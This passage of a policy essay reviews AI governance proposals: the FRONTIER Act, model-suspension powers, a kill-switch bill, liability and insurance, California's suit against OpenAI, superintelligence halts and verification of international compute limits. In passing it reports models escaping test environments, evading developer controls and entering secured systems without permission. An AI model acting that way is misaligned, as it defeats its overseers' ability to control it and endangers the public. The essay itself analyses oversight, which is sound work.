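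Compulsory audits may also lead companies to do as little as the law allows. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio that this makes it harder for assessors to win support for deeper changes. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator behind the new auditor laws, replies that strong legal requirements can prevent testing that is only for show. A legal minimum will probably help most at companies that would otherwise do nothing, and least at those that already let outsiders assess them.

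None of this is federal law yet. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act was still in committee in September and that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November. Democrats then won both houses of Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 1 December Trahan was rewriting the bill and might proceed without Obernolte. If the present Congress does not pass the bill before it ends in early January, the bill will lapse and its sponsors will have to start again. The Republican president could veto any bill that the new Congress passes.

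A major dispute is whether federal law should override state laws. The July version would stop states from imposing new transparency, audit and incident-reporting requirements for catastrophic risk. One national rule would spare developers from complying with 50 different sets of state rules, but it would also prevent states from correcting a weak federal law. Trahan's new version would reportedly override only state laws that are less strict, and would require audits of the use of AI to build better AI.

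### When use expands before the rules are ready

The EU planned to apply its duties for high-risk uses of AI, including safety components in electricity networks, from August 2026. The technical standards for complying were late, so the EU postponed the duties for infrastructure to December 2027. Until then, an operator can install an AI agent without having to meet those duties.

The effects of the delay may last longer than 16 months. The AI Act generally exempts systems already in service when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. A private grid operator that installed an agent in November 2027 might avoid the duties for years, and vendors have a reason to sell as many systems as they can before the deadline.

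Enforcing the duties without standards would also have done harm, because companies would have had to guess what regulators wanted and some safe systems would have stayed off the market. But the EU could have let operators use AI for advice, or for actions a person approves, and held back unsupervised control until the standards existed. That would have kept much of the benefit and exposed the public to less risk.

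### Powers to block a model

The FRONTIER Act would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if it poses an "imminent" catastrophic risk. A provisional order could last 45 days and a final one 90, and renewal would require new findings. The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. Breaking an order could cost up to $10 million a day.

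Anthropic has privately offered legislators its own draft bill, according to *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, a Reuters story carried by CNA about a Politico report. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls, so this bill too would not cover an honest mistake on the grid. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington for the order, and no other part of the government could suspend a model.

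Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the proposal "pretty reasonable" and more than other frontier developers had done, but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic has a clear interest in involving a judge, since the government made it suspend its best models in June without giving detailed reasons, and a judge would protect companies from such orders. But a judge also adds a step when hours may matter, and has to rely on experts whom the government and the company bring to court.

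The draft would also override some state laws. Anthropic wrote in June that states should keep full authority "absent a strong federal law", so its position is consistent only if its own bill counts as one.

The FRONTIER Act might not have prevented the June order either. It requires officials to state their reasons for an order and the conditions for lifting it, but its procedure is exclusive only for orders based on imminent catastrophic risk, so the government might still use export controls on other grounds.

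Both bills put the burden of proof on the government and set the standard high. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum post about the FRONTIER Act, objects that officials would learn of many incidents but could act only on large ones. A model's escape from its test environment would trigger a report even if it harmed nobody, as would the theft of a model's weights. To stop the model, the Secretary would have to show that something far worse was about to happen. The break-in at Hugging Face killed no one, so an order to stop the model afterwards would have had to rest on a forecast of much greater harm. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes the bill's system of verifiers, welcomed the bill but wants the government to be able to make companies close gaps before a catastrophe is imminent. The power to order more tests, or to limit who may use a model, would do this with much less disruption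 than a full suspension.

Other proposals would move the burden of proof to developers. A 2025 bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would bar developers from releasing a model unless they take part in a Department of Energy evaluation programme, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Senator Maria Cantwell's October 2026 framework calls for pre-release audits to confirm that developers meet federal safeguards, MeriTalk reports. Such requirements would catch more dangerous models but also delay more safe ones, and a shortage of auditors would lengthen the delays.

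The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to keep the ability to slow or shut down their models, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). Such a switch cannot stop a stolen copy running on someone else's computers.

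Between them, these proposals give the leading role to three different departments. The government would struggle to hire even one team able to judge a frontier model within days, so Congress would do better to choose a single department and pay for enough staff.

### Liability and insurance

Making companies pay for the harm they cause has the advantage that no official needs to estimate the risk beforehand. If the grid operator had to pay the full $50 billion for a blackout, and the chance of one was 1 in 10,000 a year, its expected loss would be $5 million a year. It would pay for any safeguard that cost less than the expected loss it prevented. With insurance, a company can see the cost of its risk before any harm occurs, because an insurer that trusts an audit can offer a lower premium to a company that passes.

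This fails when the harm exceeds the company's assets. The operator owns $2 billion, so its expected loss is $200,000 a year, or 4% of the total expected loss. It would therefore expect to lose money on a safeguard that cost $1 million a year and removed the whole risk, even though the safeguard would be well worth the cost to the country.

For example, Japanese law made nuclear operators liable without limit and required them to hold cover of 120 billion yen for each site. In 2016 the government estimated the cost of the Fukushima disaster at 21.5 trillion yen, about 180 times the required cover. By then the state had taken control of the plant's operator, and the public and electricity customers were sharing the cost.

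Compulsory insurance for the full loss would solve the problem only if insurers could pay, and some losses would be too large even for them. If 40 grids ran the same agent and one fault blacked them all out, the claims would reach $2 trillion, more than the capital of all the world's reinsurers. Insurers cope well with many small, separate losses such as car crashes, but badly with a rare loss that hits every customer at once. They also have no past claims to help them price such a loss.

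Gabriel Weil, a law professor, proposed in 2024 that courts should award punitive damages for smaller accidents that could have been much worse. Suppose 1,000 local failures costing $1 million each occur for every national blackout, and the operator would never pay $48 billion of the blackout's cost. A court could add $48 million to the damages for each local failure, so that the operator would pay for the risk before the disaster happened. But to set the right amount, the court would need to know how many small failures occur for each large one, and nobody has reliable figures.

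Liability is better suited to medium-sized harm. Two proposals in Congress, the AI Agent Accountability Act and the CLAIM Act, would let people sue the operators and developers of AI agents over hacking incidents, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). A hacked company could then recover its costs without waiting for a regulator.

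California's suit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November, tries to use existing law to prevent future harm. The state claims that OpenAI misled the public about safety and that its testing is a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that endangers a whole community. The state wants a judge to order changes and make the company give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI developer has found, and says it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

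The state is also seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents OpenAI reported as one violation, the two named defendants would owe $400,000 in total. A court might count violations differently and reach a much larger sum, but an order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more. No court has yet ruled on the claims.

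The state also has a financial interest in the industry it is suing. California attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and this helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The suit shows that a state with this interest will still go to court, but it is less certain that it would ask for a remedy that seriously slowed the industry.

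### Halts until safety is shown

Some researchers think that none of these rules is strong enough for superintelligence, because a mistake might leave no one alive to enforce them. In October 2025, researchers and public figures launched a statement calling for a ban on developing it. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build it safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supported the work. Tens of thousands of people had signed the statement by the end of the year.

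The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, has worked out how such a ban might operate. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) distinguish an "Off Switch", the laws, technology and institutions that would make a worldwide stop possible, from a "Halt", the decision to stop. People who think a halt is premature may still want the switch, just as the grid operator keeps trained controllers without planning to withdraw the agent.

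Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, describe a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring above 10²². The FRONTIER Act's threshold is 10,000 times higher than the lower limit. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, used about four times as much computing as the ban would allow. Owners of more than 16 top-end chips, worth about $500,000, would have to keep them in monitored facilities. The coalition would also restrict research into better training methods, since these would let developers build more capable models within the limits. People could keep using today's AI during the halt, which might last for decades.

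Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a milder call in September. According to CNA, he asked the industry to slow down because he feared that a group of AI agents could take over "the entire internet" within six to 12 months. Trump dismissed such calls as "negative forces". Slower development gives safety researchers more time for each new model but does not require anyone to show that the next model is safe.

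In Congress, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would pause advanced development until a new federal agency exists to protect the public. Creating an agency is much easier than reaching a scientific consensus, and it would not show that anyone had solved the technical problem. The bill's definition of superintelligence may also be too broad. According to Crowell & Moring, its criteria include the ability to speed up AI research and to get into secured systems without permission, and models did both in 2026.

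#### Lost benefits

The most direct objection to a halt is that people would lose the medicines and wealth that better AI could bring, and some would die waiting. Scher and colleagues accept that their plan would give up benefits and impose costs on industry and financial markets. They reply that many experts put the chance of extinction at around 10%, a risk no other industry would be allowed to impose. If that figure is right, the case for waiting is strong whenever waiting would substantially reduce the risk. But the figure comes from opinion surveys, and researchers have no past cases to check it against.

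The losses from a halt also depend on the use. A grid agent built on an existing model could stay in service during a halt, and its operator would lose only future improvements.

In an essay quoted by the Los Angeles Times, Sam Altman, who leads OpenAI, and Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, argue instead that spreading AI widely lets more people help build defences. They compare AI to cars, which society made safer with better roads and seat belts while people went on driving. This argument is persuasive for harms that are frequent and survivable, such as fraud, but not for an accident that leaves no chance to try again.

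#### Rivals

If only careful countries stop, the others will overtake them. Scher and colleagues agree, and estimate that a pause by the United States alone might last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A pause by both the United States and China might last a couple of years before someone else caught up. They therefore want a worldwide agreement, with sanctions for countries that refuse to join, though they admit that the political will for one does not exist.

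The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit nuclear weapons while each still wanted an advantage, which is some reason for optimism. But by then both had seen what the weapons could do. Governments might not take the risk from AI as seriously until after a disaster, when a halt could come too late to help.

#### Enforcement

Inspectors enforcing a halt would have to find fairly small groups of hidden chips in any country. If each top-end chip carries out about 500 trillion useful operations a second, 16 chips would take four years to reach the training limit of 10²⁴ operations, but a thousand would take only 23 days. The limit on unmonitored chips therefore matters at least as much as the limit on training.

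The powers needed to do this could also be abused. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would create some routes to authoritarian rule, though they think uncontrolled development creates more. Barnett and Scher rate the danger of harmful political "lock-in" as medium under a halt and high under a US government project to race ahead. Barnett and Scher favour the halt, and these ratings are their own judgements. Limits on research would be especially hard to enforce, because an idea for a better training method can fit in an email.

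### Checking agreements between states

Neither China nor the United States would accept limits on its AI if it could not check that the other was keeping to them. Baker and colleagues divide this check into four tasks for inspectors, who must confirm that each declared model came from the training its owner describes, that it has the properties the agreement requires, that known data centres are doing nothing undeclared, and that there are no hidden data centres. They propose six layers of verification, each of which would gather evidence on these tasks in a different way.

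| Layer | How it works | Main weakness | State of readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | The chip keeps protected records of what it runs | Countries may not trust the manufacturer; older chips may need replacing | Basic features are common, but countries could probably evade them |
| Network taps | Devices that both sides have examined record data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware | Not ready |
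| Power meters and other sensors | Inspectors repeat part of the declared work and check that it explains the electricity used | Inspectors need separate computers that both sides trust | Not ready |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations in confidence | A violation may involve only a few loyal people | Ready to start |
| Interviews with staff | Inspectors look for inconsistent accounts | Some people lie well | Could start with little preparation |
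| Intelligence work | Each country spies on the other | Other countries cannot easily check the findings | Already in use |

Nobody knows how well the last three layers would work. If each had a 30% chance of exposing a secret project, and they failed independently, the chance that at least one would succeed is about 66%. But a government that hires only loyal staff and keeps the project small makes all three less likely to succeed, so the true figure could be much lower. Technical layers would help because they do not depend on anyone talking.

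The technical layers could start with easier cases, such as network taps and sensors. These are the best prospect for existing hardware because they can be added to chips that data centres already own. Security features inside new chips could eventually be less prone to error, but countries would have to wait for manufacturers to adopt the designs. Each tool would also need protection against misuse, since a device that lets inspectors see what a chip is doing might help a spy steal the model.

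Baker and colleagues designed all six layers to oversee thousands of chips running for months. Enforcing MIRI's halt would require detecting far smaller training runs, such as one on a thousand chips, which could break the halt's training limit in 23 days. For now, verification research therefore offers more support for an agreement to test the largest models before release than for a complete halt. It also cannot show which limit governments should choose. Two countries could confirm that neither had used more than 10²⁴ operations to train a model, even as better training methods made models below that limit dangerous.
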